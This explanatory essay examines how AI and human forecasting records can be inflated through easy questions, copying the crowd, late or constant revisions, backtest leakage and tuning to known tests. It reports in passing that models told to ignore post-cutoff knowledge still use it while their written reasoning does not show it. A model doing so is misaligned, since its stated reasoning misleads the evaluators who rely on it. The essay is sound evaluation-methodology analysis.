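A forecaster who answers every question in a set can still benefit from selection if the person who wrote the questions chose them to suit the forecaster. A commenter in the online discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* suggests that a forecasting firm could build its reputation by learning to write questions that look harder than they are. For example, a question about whether a central bank will change its interest rate sounds difficult, but the bank may have made its decision almost certain weeks earlier. A register of the firm's forecasts doesn't reveal how easy the questions were, but comparing those forecasts with a market price or another forecaster's answers to the same questions does.

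Many question sets also have a predictable answer, because questions often ask whether something unusual will happen before a deadline, and usually it doesn't. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues found in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) that the models of the time tended to guess that most events were unlikely. In many question sets most events were in fact unlikely, so this habit could improve a model's score without any forecasting ability. Splitting one question into many has a similar effect. If a tester asks about each of the 30 teams that could win a basketball championship, a forecaster who says 1/30 for every team gets a Brier score of 0.032.

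The mix of topics also affects how a forecaster compares with the crowd. In a test of only sports questions, Halawi and colleagues' system would have looked almost as good as the crowd (0.175 against 0.171), but it was far behind on arts and recreation (0.221 against 0.146). They warn against drawing strong conclusions from single categories, which contain fewer questions.

Yang and colleagues take their questions from Kalshi, partly to avoid the bias that comes from designing their own. Sports made up 76% of the questions, because Kalshi lists what people want to bet on. They repeated the comparison on a more balanced mix and report that the main patterns held.

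Filtering questions can favour either people or AI. Halawi and colleagues reduced 48,754 questions to 5,516, partly by removing Manifold and Polymarket questions with few forecasts or little trading. Small crowds tend to be less accurate, so this probably made the human forecasts harder to beat. In their live test, Gu and colleagues filtered out situations in which language models do badly. That is sensible for a trader, but it would favour the AI in a contest with people.

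These choices are harder to see when a program writes the questions, because it applies them thousands of times. A program that works from news articles will mostly write questions about subjects with plenty of text online, which bots can read much faster than people can. It will rarely write one about a local dispute that only residents follow.

The source that settles a question matters too. de Neufville writes that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, work that few people would do for a single forecast. He also notes that AI agents can't always read pages that people can, especially pages that rely on JavaScript. If a question depends on the latest figure in an interactive chart, a person may be able to read it when a bot can't.

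If the same model writes, answers and resolves the questions, it is likely to read any ambiguous wording the same way each time. A person who reads it differently then loses points without having forecast badly. The tester can reduce this risk by having a different model or a person decide the unclear cases.

A tester can have a program write 1,000 questions and keep only 200. Readers can check whether the choice was fair if the tester removes vague questions before anyone has forecast them and publishes the rejected ones. But if the tester removes questions after seeing the model's forecasts, the model has in effect skipped 800 questions, even though its record shows an answer to all 200 that remain.

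## When a forecast is made and whether it could be copied

A question can be much easier for a forecaster who answers it weeks after another, because the later forecaster can use news that arrived in between.

Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of getting through a committee and, if it does, an 80% chance of passing the final vote. Before the committee meets, the right forecast is 40%, and a forecaster who gives it expects a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. After the committee has decided, the right forecast is either 80% or 0%, and the expected score is 0.08. A forecaster who waits for the committee but then misjudges the odds, saying 60% if the bill survives and 5% if it doesn't, expects about 0.10. That is less than half the score of the early forecaster, who gave the right forecast for the time.

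### Accuracy by time before resolution

Forecasts on real questions also tend to be more accurate when they are made later. In the 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues, the crowd's Brier score was 0.013 worse on the first three of the five forecasting dates than over all five. Yang and colleagues compared AI models with market prices, grouping forecasts by the time left before resolution, down to the last three hours. Both the models and the market generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market price far from resolution, but the market was the most accurate close to it, because traders reacted to breaking news faster than the models did. Whether a tester finds the models or the market more accurate therefore tends to depend on when the forecasts were made.

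Some tests use the same horizon, the time between the forecast and the answer, for every question. *Hindcast* (2026), which replays old prediction markets for AI models, sets each forecast one day before the market closes. This treats the models equally, but a good score one day ahead is weak evidence about forecasts made a month ahead, when much less of the relevant news has arrived.

Calibration also depends on timing, and the effect varies by topic. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) sorted 58.7 million trades on Kalshi and 135.6 million on Polymarket into nine groups by time left before the close, from less than an hour to more than a month. Political prices were too close to 50%, while weather prices shortly before the close tended to be too extreme. The paper estimated that Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. Judging forecasts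 by when they were made requires exact times, and the paper found that Polymarket's recorded times could be off by about three hours. It therefore left out the two shortest groups when comparing the platforms.

### Averaging over a question's life

Metaculus deals with timing by scoring a forecaster at every moment a question is open and then averaging the scores. In its example, a binary question is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster first predicts on the second day and revises on the third and fifth.

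| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast standing | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The forecast from day 3 still stands on day 4, so it counts twice. Real scores use exact times instead of whole days, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

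The forecaster's coverage is 80% because she had a forecast standing on four days out of five. If she had entered only her 80% forecast, on the last day, her coverage would have been 20% and her score +14, even though that was her best forecast. Someone who forecast 70% at the start and never updated it would have scored +49.

A forecaster scores zero for the time before their first forecast, so anyone who expects to score above zero benefits from starting as early as possible. The Peer score compares forecasts in effect at the same time, which removes part of a late forecaster's advantage. They get credit for newer information only against rivals who haven't updated their forecasts.

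### Questions that can resolve early

Some questions can resolve Yes on any day but can resolve No only at the end. Metaculus' example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If the score were an average over only the days before resolution, forecasters could gain an advantage by starting close to 100% and coming down later. If a landing happened next month, the high early forecasts would make up the whole score. Without a landing, they would be a small part of an average over several years.

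For example, a question might be open for ten years and ask about an event with a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the decade. Under the faulty rule, a forecaster who revises daily would get the best expected log score by forecasting 69% on the first day.

Metaculus prevents this by giving everyone a score of 0 for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close, and including that time in the average. It calls this score truncation. Each day then has the same weight however the question resolves, as if it were a separate small question. But correct forecasts can earn few points. Someone who forecasts 99% on a five-year question that resolves Yes after one year gets about +20 instead of +99.

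Metaculus gives another example of how early resolution can make an optimist look more accurate than they are. Ten five-year questions each have a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week, and any that don't will resolve No after five years. An optimist forecasts 99% on all ten. After a week, five have resolved, all of them Yes, and the optimist's record looks perfect. After five years, the other five resolve No, so only half of the 99% forecasts have come true.

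The optimist could also hide the mistake by changing the remaining forecasts to 1% in the second week. The only difference from an honest forecaster, who said 50% and then did the same, would be the scores for the first week. An honest 50% earns a Baseline score of 0 for that week. The optimist's 99% earns the following, added up over the questions:

| Scoring rule | Five questions that resolved Yes | Five still open | Total |
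|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the time before resolution | +493 | −11 | +482 |
| Score of 0 after early resolution | +2 | −11 | −9 |

Truncation turns a large reward for exaggerating into a small loss, but it doesn't fix the leaderboard. After one week, the optimist would still have five good scores and no final bad ones.

Metaculus handles this by fixing each question's time period in advance. Its accuracy rankings cover periods of one, two, five, ten or more years, and each question belongs to the shortest period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close. A question that opened in 2016 and was scheduled to close in 2019 belongs to the 2016–2020 ranking, even if it resolved in its first week. So the optimist's five successes stay in the same ranking as the five failures. The periods also separate long questions from short ones, which may call for different skills.

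The drawback is that a five-year ranking takes too long to help anyone choose a bot today. By the time it is final, the bot's maker will probably have replaced the underlying model several times.

Early resolution can also spoil a test that sets forecast dates by counting back from the closing date. Suppose a market asks whether a minister will resign before December 31 and closes as soon as she does. If the tester requests a forecast "one day before closing" and that date is June 3, a forecaster who sees both the forecast date and the deadline can infer that the answer is Yes, because a No would have closed in December. The tester can avoid this by setting the forecast date in advance, for example 30 days after the question opens.

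### Copying the crowd

Copying the Metaculus Community Prediction works because it is better than most of the forecasters who contribute to it. According to Metaculus, it is less noisy and less biased than they are, and it updates more often.

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla forecast 90%, 70% and 40%, so the median is 70%. Suppose a fourth person who knows nothing about the question copies the median. His Peer score is +10.3 if the answer is Yes and +13.5 if it is No. A program can check the crowd's forecast every minute and copy each change.

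Copies also make the crowd's forecast worse because they enter the median without adding information. The Community Prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, so a bot that keeps updating its copy has more influence than someone who thought hard about the question a month ago. With enough copiers, the median would react slowly when a few well-informed people changed their minds.

Metaculus' main defence against copying is the hidden period, a stretch at the start of many tournament questions when nobody can see the Community Prediction. A copier has to wait until it ends, but on a question that is open for 30 days with a hidden period of 3 days, they lose only 10% of the coverage. Metaculus therefore sometimes gives the hidden period extra weight. If it counts for 50% of coverage, someone who starts forecasting when the Community Prediction appears can reach at most 50% coverage, however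 short the hidden period was, and if it counts for 100%, they get zero.

A high weight on the first three days also affects people who aren't copying. At 100%, someone who first hears of the question on the fourth day gets no coverage for her forecast, however good it is. At 50%, those three days count as much as the remaining 27, when most of the news is likely to arrive.

Hiding the crowd's forecast also inconveniences readers. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a Metaculus visitor complained of finding an interesting question and having to come back in three weeks to see the forecast. The site exists partly to publish forecasts, but it withholds them while a question is new, when people are most curious about it.

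Hiding forecasts for a period does not stop forecasters from copying other sources, either. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters, describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecaster, market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market. According to its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it had relied heavily on trackers based on market prices. A similar dependence on market prices appeared on the benchmark ForecastBench.

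A bot that copies the market is useful to someone who only wants a good number, but its record is little evidence of how well it would do on a question without a market. It also can't show any advantage over the market, because that requires a different forecast. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, reports that in September 2025 its superforecasters kept the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%, before the AI moved toward the others. The cut came, but the advantage on that single question was small, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064.

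### Spot scores

A spot score counts only the forecast that stands at one fixed moment, which is when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction unless it announces otherwise. The formula is the same as for the ordinary score, and coverage is either 100% or 0%. Copying the revealed forecast doesn't raise the score, and neither does hunting for stale questions or revising every day.

A spot score depends heavily on the moment chosen. In the five-day example, the forecaster averaged +27, but her spot score would be 0 on day 1, −32 on day 2, +49 on day 3 and +68 on day 5. If a question's hidden period lasts a week, forecasters also have a reason to wait until the last minute of that week, because forecasting early earns no extra credit and waiting lets them use more news. A bot whose server is down at the chosen moment gets nothing for the question.

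Spot scores also leave out everything a forecaster does after the fixed moment. Two forecasters who gave the same forecast at that moment get the same score, even if one responded to a later decisive announcement within the hour and the other ignored it for a month.

Metaculus uses spot scores in its FutureEval bot tournaments, which include the spring 2026 contest between bots and paid Pros. Questions in these tournaments are open only briefly, which leaves forecasters little to gain by waiting. In one 2025 tournament, each question was open for only two hours, so all the bots had nearly the same news. In spring 2026, Metaculus also hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

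Individual forecasters can keep a similar record. Entropic Thoughts' *Retrospective*, written by an entrant in a Metaculus Quarterly Cup, reports his "blind" average Brier score as 0.18, which counts only forecasts he made while the Community Prediction was hidden. Readers can be fairly sure that he didn't get this score by copying the crowd, but they would need other people's blind scores on the same questions to judge whether it is good.

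### What constant revision is worth

Time-averaging was designed for people, who revise their forecasts when they have time. It gives a bot that updates daily a new way to gain points. If each of the fifty or so questions in a Metaculus Cup is open for 30 days, forecasting every question daily would take 1,500 forecasts. At the prices bot makers have reported, these would cost between $6 and $2,100. A person who spent fifteen minutes on each would need 375 hours.

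Mantic, the startup behind the bot manticAI, says it made a new forecast every day for a Cup question about how much solar capacity China would install in July 2025.

The size of the advantage depends on when the news comes. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, an announcement on the evening of day 10 makes the event nearly certain, and the answer is Yes. A bot forecasts 60% at first and 95% from day 11. A person's first forecast is better, at 70%.

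| Forecaster | Time-averaged Baseline score | Spot score on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that revises every day | +70.5 | +26.3 |
| Person who never comes back | +48.5 | +48.5 |
| Person who changes to 95% on day 15 | +72.0 | +48.5 |

The bot beats the person who never returns, although its first forecast was further off. The spot score gives the opposite result. But the person who returns once, four days late, beats the bot on both scores. She doesn't need to revise every day to keep up, but she can't tell in advance when news will come. With fifty open questions, she has to keep checking all of them, and most checks will turn up nothing new.

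Revising often helps only if the revisions are right. A forecaster who should stay at 50% all month but goes to 40% or 60% each day in response to unimportant headlines has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse each day, like the less accurate forecaster in MacKay's coin-toss example. A proper score averaged over time therefore penalizes unwarranted revisions.

Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023. Traders in interest-rate futures shifted sharply toward betting that the US central bank would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the central bank had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. An AI that follows market prices would have shifted with the traders. Good Judgment chose this example to make its point, so it doesn't show how often leaving a forecast unchanged is the better choice.

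### Contests that reward revision and contests that don't

Metaculus runs contests of both kinds.

| Contest | Who competes | Does revising a forecast pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup | People and bots, but bots can't win prizes | Yes, scores are averaged over time |
| Market Pulse, on finance | People and bots, both eligible for prizes | Yes, bots have to update throughout each question |
| FutureEval bot tournaments | Bots, with Pros answering some of the same questions | No, spot scores |

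Mantic's bot came eighth of 549 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, making it the first bot to finish in a Cup's top ten. Forecasters had expected the best bot to reach 40% of the average score of the top people, but it reached more than 80%. The Community Prediction would have finished five places higher than the bot. A Metaculus engineer warned against reading too much into the result, because the contest had only about 60 questions and most entrants were amateurs, some of whom answered only a few questions.

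Diligent forecasters can raise their Cup totals by answering more questions, answering them earlier and revising their forecasts more often. The effect of answering more questions is the easiest to see in the published results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came 37th of 551 in the same summer Cup. It was also 37th of the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had also answered that many. In autumn 2025 it came 23rd of 539, and 23rd of the 42 who had answered most of the questions. The pattern in spring 2026 was similar.

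A bot like this ranks in the top 7% or better of the whole field, but roughly average or below among people who made a full effort. Much of its high placing came from beating people who had left most of the questions blank. Participation alone doesn't explain Mantic's eighth place, which is more impressive because Mantic also finished well above most of the fully active entrants.

It is harder to tell how much Mantic gained from starting early and revising daily, but comparing two tournaments gives a clue. Mantic reports that it came fourth in the autumn 2025 Cup, ahead of six professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, which used spot scores and so removed that advantage, it came fourth among the bots. On the 99 questions that the Pros also answered, it came 19th, behind all ten of them.

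This fits the idea that constant revision helped Mantic in the Cup, but there are other explanations. The questions and the season were different. The Pros in FutureEval were also paid to answer the shared questions, while a professional who enters a Cup may skip many. Mantic averaged +12.9 over the 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 21.1, which includes the averages of several people and bots ranked above it.

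Results from summer 2026 suggest that diligence in revising forecasts no longer explains the bots' success by itself. In that season's FutureEval comparison, which gives no credit for revision, Wilson found that Pros took six of the top ten places and bots took four. In the Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, according to de Neufville. If revision had been the bots' main strength, we would expect them to do much worse without it. The Pros are also stronger opponents than the typical Cup entrant, which makes the bots' four places more impressive, though the two fields are too different for an exact comparison.

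Results from the Market Pulse contest suggest that regular updating isn't enough to do well either. Mantic came 17th of 147 in the last quarter of 2025, with more than double the score of the next best AI. Every bot could have run daily, so a lead this large probably came partly from better forecasts, though some makers may not have set their bots to update.

A better test would compare the same bots and people on the same questions under both rules. Metaculus could calculate a spot score for every Cup entrant from the forecast times it already records, and see how many places the bots lose. Wilson and Bash mention that Metaculus also included some Quarterly Cup questions in its bot tournament of early 2025. A maker who entered a bot in both contests could compare the scores of its single and revised forecasts on those shared questions to see how much revising changed the score.

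### Whether diligence counts as skill

One argument for counting diligence is that clients want it. A government office that follows two hundred risks needs up-to-date forecasts on all of them. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs the forecasting initiative at the think tank RAND, has said that he needs a forecaster as good as the crowd across all his questions more than he needs one as good as a superforecaster. Bots appeal to him mainly because they don't tire.

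Good Judgment argues that updates should count because discussing and updating forecasts are essential to how superforecasters work. It objects that the human scores on ForecastBench come from people who mostly worked alone in July 2024 and hardly updated. On this view, a test that allows only one forecast per question also leaves out part of human forecasters' skill. Good Judgment would like a competition that runs continuously, allows updates and uses questions with many different time horizons.

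de Neufville doubts that judgment and diligence can be separated. He writes that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long, while an AI can do the analysis. A language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. A bot that reads every relevant document may then reach a better forecast than an expert with good instincts, even on the first day and with no revisions at all.

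The opposing view is that a contest should measure who is better at thinking about the future, and that reading an announcement first is a different ability. Astral Codex Ten credits some of the AI systems' success in prediction markets to their being "faster and more diligent than humans". They can look at hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find a single good bet. An amateur with a job can't match that, and losing to these systems doesn't mean her judgment is worse. Metaculus staff similarly thought that a ranking they considered, based on forecasts made before the crowd's forecast is revealed, would reward judgment without requiring people to follow the news constantly.

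Both views are reasonable, but they suit different uses of a track record. A company that has to decide on Friday whether to build a factory will act on one forecast, so it should look at spot scores from a similar horizon. An office that monitors risks for months should look at time-averaged scores. A bot with a high time-averaged score but a mediocre spot score is a good choice for the office but a doubtful one for the company. To judge which use a forecaster suits, readers need both scores, the forecaster's coverage, and the typical number of revisions per answer.

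The difference in diligence between people and bots may also shrink. De Neufville notes that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information. A person could have a program watch all fifty questions of a Cup and alert her when something important happens. She would then only need to make the few revisions that matter, though her record would no longer be purely human.

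## Tests on events that have already happened

Building a track record normally takes months or years, because the scorer has to wait for the questions to resolve. In a backtest, the tester asks a model about events whose outcomes are already known, tries to make sure the model doesn't know them, and scores its "forecasts" the same day.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) present a recent example, FABench, in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They picked July 1, 2026 as the forecast date and collected 287 questions that had resolved by mid-September. One was whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, and the statistics office published that estimate on August 13. Eight AI models then researched the questions with search tools designed to return only material published before July 1.

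A test on past events is fair only if the model's training data ends before the outcomes, the search results contain nothing newer than the forecast date, and the wording of the questions gives no hint of the answers. Information about an outcome that reaches the model is called leakage, and it usually makes the model look like a better forecaster than it is.

### When a model's knowledge ends

Developers often state a training cut-off, the date at which a model's training data ends, to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable rather than to help testers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o when President Biden had met China's President Xi in 2023. The model's stated cut-off was October 2023, and its answer identified no such meeting. When they told the model that its cut-off was November 2023,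 it gave the correct date, November 15. This doesn't prove that the training data included later information, because the press had already discussed a November visit in October and the day could have been a guess.

A stated cut-off may also cover only the main stage of training, and developers often add newer data afterward. Some developers state no cut-off. Only three of the eight models that searched in FABench had a stated cut-off, and Wang and colleagues worked out the other five from release histories. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cut-off, or using only events after the model's release. Either rule leaves fewer questions to test on, especially for the newest models.

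An easier approach is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without this instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cut-offs than on those that resolved later, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21.

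Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned events after the cutoff date they were told to follow, but their gap was larger than the other models' gap (0.097 against 0.067).

### Measuring what a model remembers

Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can raise false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the crowd, on the earlier half of the questions. A model knows the most about the months just before its cut-off, and this legitimate knowledge helps it forecast the following weeks, which produces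 the same pattern as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie instead looked for a sudden change at the cut-off, because memory of outcomes stops there while useful background knowledge should fade gradually. They compared GPT-5.5's backtest scores with forecasts that related models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage in Brier score fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off, which suggests leakage. They found no significant leakage in five other models, although their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

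To measure how much exposure to outcomes matters, researchers trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. For the copy that saw the outcomes, one document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

Even a vague memory of an outcome improves a model's score a lot. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). The score improves most where the forecast without memory would have been worst, so leakage makes a model look especially good at predicting surprises.

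### Search results from the future

Models forecast much better with recent news, so testers usually let them search the web with a date limit. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well these limits work in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched for pages from before each question opened.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
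|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly pointed to the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since they were first published. A search about North Korean missile launches, limited to before November 2021, returned a 2017 database that its owners had updated through 2023. Another result was a 2016 article with a list of related stories, one about a launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A missing event can also be a clue. A timeline of US-Iran conflicts that ran to 2025 listed no war, which nearly settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

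El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages that stated the answer or strongly pointed to it, and 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages. They had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured leakage more directly because they had saved what search services returned while their questions were still open. After 60 of the questions had settled, they reran the same searches with date filters. The results from one service, Exa, practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions, because its filter removed pages with late dates but let through undated ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with the saved results and 0.080 with Exa's later ones. All the questions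 were due to close within two weeks of the start, so leakage doesn't need years to build up.

Search results can hint at later events even after updated pages are removed, because today's search engines rank old pages using more recent information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 outbreak, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

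Filters can also make a test too hard. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses an AI filter to block pages that are too new or reveal the answer. Wang and colleagues object that the filter has access to the answer. In one case it blocked a legitimate prediction of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction was right.

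Not every backtest with web search shows large leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.1159 on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. A judge flagged the questions on which the system seemed to have used later information. The score was 0.1161 without those questions, and would have been 0.1166 if the system had answered 50% on each of them. This is good evidence against obvious leakage, but a judge can easily miss subtler kinds, such as a biased ranking of search results. The system also scored 0.100 on 64 markets that were still open when it made its forecasts, compared with 0.111 for the market price. That sample is too small to show whether the system is better than the market, but it does suggest that the system's accuracy didn't depend on leakage.

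### Questions chosen with hindsight

A question can leak its answer by being in a backtest. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and can already grade the answer. The answer must be Yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet be sure of a No. Similarly, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is No.

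At least 3.8% of the questions in the 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in a set called PROPHET. Testers can avoid this problem by including a question only if they could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers, had it been correct. For most questions, this means waiting until the deadline has passed.

FABench doesn't fully follow this rule. One example in its paper is a Polymarket question on whether GPT-6 would come out by September 30, 2026. Wang and colleagues kept only Polymarket questions that had resolved by September 16. If GPT-6 hadn't come out by then, the question would still have been open and they would have excluded it, so it could enter the set only if the answer was Yes. Some questions in the set have deadlines as late as the end of 2026. Of all 287 questions, 62% resolved Yes, perhaps partly because of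 this selection.

Writing questions from news articles creates a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so a forecaster who knows where the questions come from should say Yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions in this set and gave it no news. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. With the same method, it got only 55% of Yes-or-No questions from Metaculus and 59% of those from Manifold right, where guessing gives 50%.

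Some questions even contain the answer. Wang and colleagues report that this was true of more than 40% of the questions first selected for OpenForesight, another news-based set, before its makers edited them.

FABench avoids much of this by searching calendars and news from before the forecast date for events that were still pending. It also sets numerical thresholds by fixed rules, such as using the latest figure published by that date. But AI agents wrote some of the questions in the first release when the outcomes were already visible online.

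### Tuning on the same questions

A developer can run a backtest, change the prompt and run it again the same afternoon. After many rounds, the version with the best score has partly adapted to the test, and because it is the best of many, it has probably been lucky too.

Much of an improvement in a forecasting system's score can depend on the questions used to tune it, as tests of the AIA Forecaster show. The average of the system's repeated forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Its developers then adjusted the probabilities with a flexible curve. The score improved to 0.1097 when they fitted the curve to other questions from the same benchmark, but only to 0.1134 when they fitted it to an older question set. They instead used a simpler correction, with a strength fixed in advance by earlier research, which scored 0.1076.

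Tuning can also favour versions that gamble on one big event. Suppose that each event in a backtest has a 2/3 chance of happening if one party wins an election and a 1/3 chance if the other does, and that the parties are equally likely to win. Before the election, the best forecast for every event is 50%, which has an average log score of about −0.69. A version that assumes the first party will win gives every event 67%, and scores about −0.64 if that party wins but −0.87 if it loses. If a developer tests versions that bet on each party, one of them will probably beat the 50% version whoever wins, and a developer who keeps the top scorer will discard the 50% version. Paleka and colleagues recommend running the test from several forecast dates, so that the same gamble can't succeed every time.

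Training a model on past questions causes a related problem. Once the model has learned who won an election, it can easily "forecast" who won the primaries. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but the model then always knows what happened just before each question, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

### What a clean backtest can show

The strongest argument for backtests is that they let a developer compare two versions of a system quickly. Confirming a small difference between versions can take well over a thousand questions, and a developer can't wait years for that many to resolve after every change. Wang and colleagues got 532 more questions by running their question-writing program for a second date, March 1, 2026, though questions that share a date are not fully independent.

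A backtest can also hold everything constant except the part being compared, which is hard to do when each system searches the live web. Tao and colleagues gave four AI models the same saved search results, and the models' Brier scores differed by at most 0.027. When they kept the model the same and changed the search service, the score moved by up to 0.043. In another comparison, a model that kept short notes between forecasts did about as well as one that reread all the earlier results, while reading half as much text.

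Leakage doesn't always cancel out in such comparisons. A version that searches more will also find more leaked pages, so the test may overstate the quality of its research. In FABench, the models that read the most pages gained the most from searching. But when Wang and colleagues limited the models to pages captured before July 1, about four-fifths of the average gain remained, so most of it can't have come from updated pages.

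Saving pages before the outcome is the safest way to control what a model can find. FABench's archive has about 20 million news pages, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. FABench also uses pages from the live web, which an AI reviewer screens without seeing the question or the answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found only 14 that the AI reviewer had wrongly let through.

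*FutureSim* (2026) is stricter and doesn't allow live web search. Its models can read only a folder of news articles, to which the program adds each day's articles as the simulated date advances. The drawback is that a model can't find anything outside the folder, such as a company announcement that no news site covered.

Leakage through training data is harder to remove, but testers can sometimes estimate it and correct for it. For example, if leakage improved a model's Brier score by 0.03, to 0.15, Zhang and Stadie would report 0.18. They conclude that testers can still use backtests if they have a reliable reference point, such as a known training cut-off or a similar model that can't have seen the answers. But an estimate made at the cut-off applies only to questions that resolved around that time, so it may be wrong for the whole set.

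A clean backtest can support the claim that one version of a model forecast better than another on a particular set of questions with the same information. Researchers can also use it to compare a model with the market price at the forecast date, which nobody can change afterwards. It is much weaker evidence of how the model will do next year, on other topics or over longer periods. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), researchers still need to check directly whether results from replayed archives agree with live performance.

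### Why some benchmarks use only open questions

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench* entirely from questions whose answers nobody knew when the forecasts were due. They give three reasons. A fixed set of past questions becomes useless once new models have trained on data from that period. Models' training cut-off dates are often estimates, and later training can add newer information. Developers also have a financial incentive to exaggerate their models' accuracy, and subtle tuning to a known test is hard to detect.

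ForecastBench releases 1,000 questions every two weeks and gives teams of AI developers 24 hours to submit their forecasts. The outcomes don't exist yet, so a model can't have memorized them and its developer can't tune it to match them.

Because the benchmark asks about future events, a developer who changes a prompt today may not learn for months whether the change helped. Some of the questions ask about events up to ten years away, so the benchmark scores market questions against the latest crowd forecast until they resolve.

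Tao and colleagues try to combine the advantages of both methods in ForecastGym. Every two days, it records what four search services return for questions that are still open. Once the questions resolve, researchers can test models on the saved results as often as they like. Collecting results for the first 150 questions cost about $130. But the saved results cover only the searches chosen at the time, so testing a new way of searching means collecting results again.

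Newer models also have to be tested on new questions. GPT-6.1 Sol came out the day after the first collection ended, and Tao and colleagues left it out of their ranking because it might have had access to the outcomes. To rank it fairly, they would have to collect new questions, and its score on those would not be directly comparable with the older models' scores on the first set.

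## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Testers often have to compare forecasters who answered different questions, because new AI models keep appearing after old questions have resolved and few people have time to answer as many questions as a bot. Raw averages don't work for this because they favor forecasters who answered easier questions. Several corrections exist, and each relies on an assumption about how forecasters would have done on questions they didn't answer.

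Suppose four questions have resolved. Dana answered the first two, Fay answered the last two, and Eli answered all four. The table shows the probability each forecaster gave to the actual outcome, with the Brier score in brackets (lower is better).

| Question | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% (0.04) | 90% (0.01) | |
| 2 | 70% (0.09) | 80% (0.04) | |
| 3 | | 40% (0.36) | 50% (0.25) |
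| 4 | | 30% (0.49) | 40% (0.36) |
| Average Brier score | 0.065 | 0.225 | 0.305 |

Dana has the best average and Fay the worst. But Eli beat Dana on both questions they shared, and Fay beat Eli on both questions those two shared.

### Filling in missing forecasts

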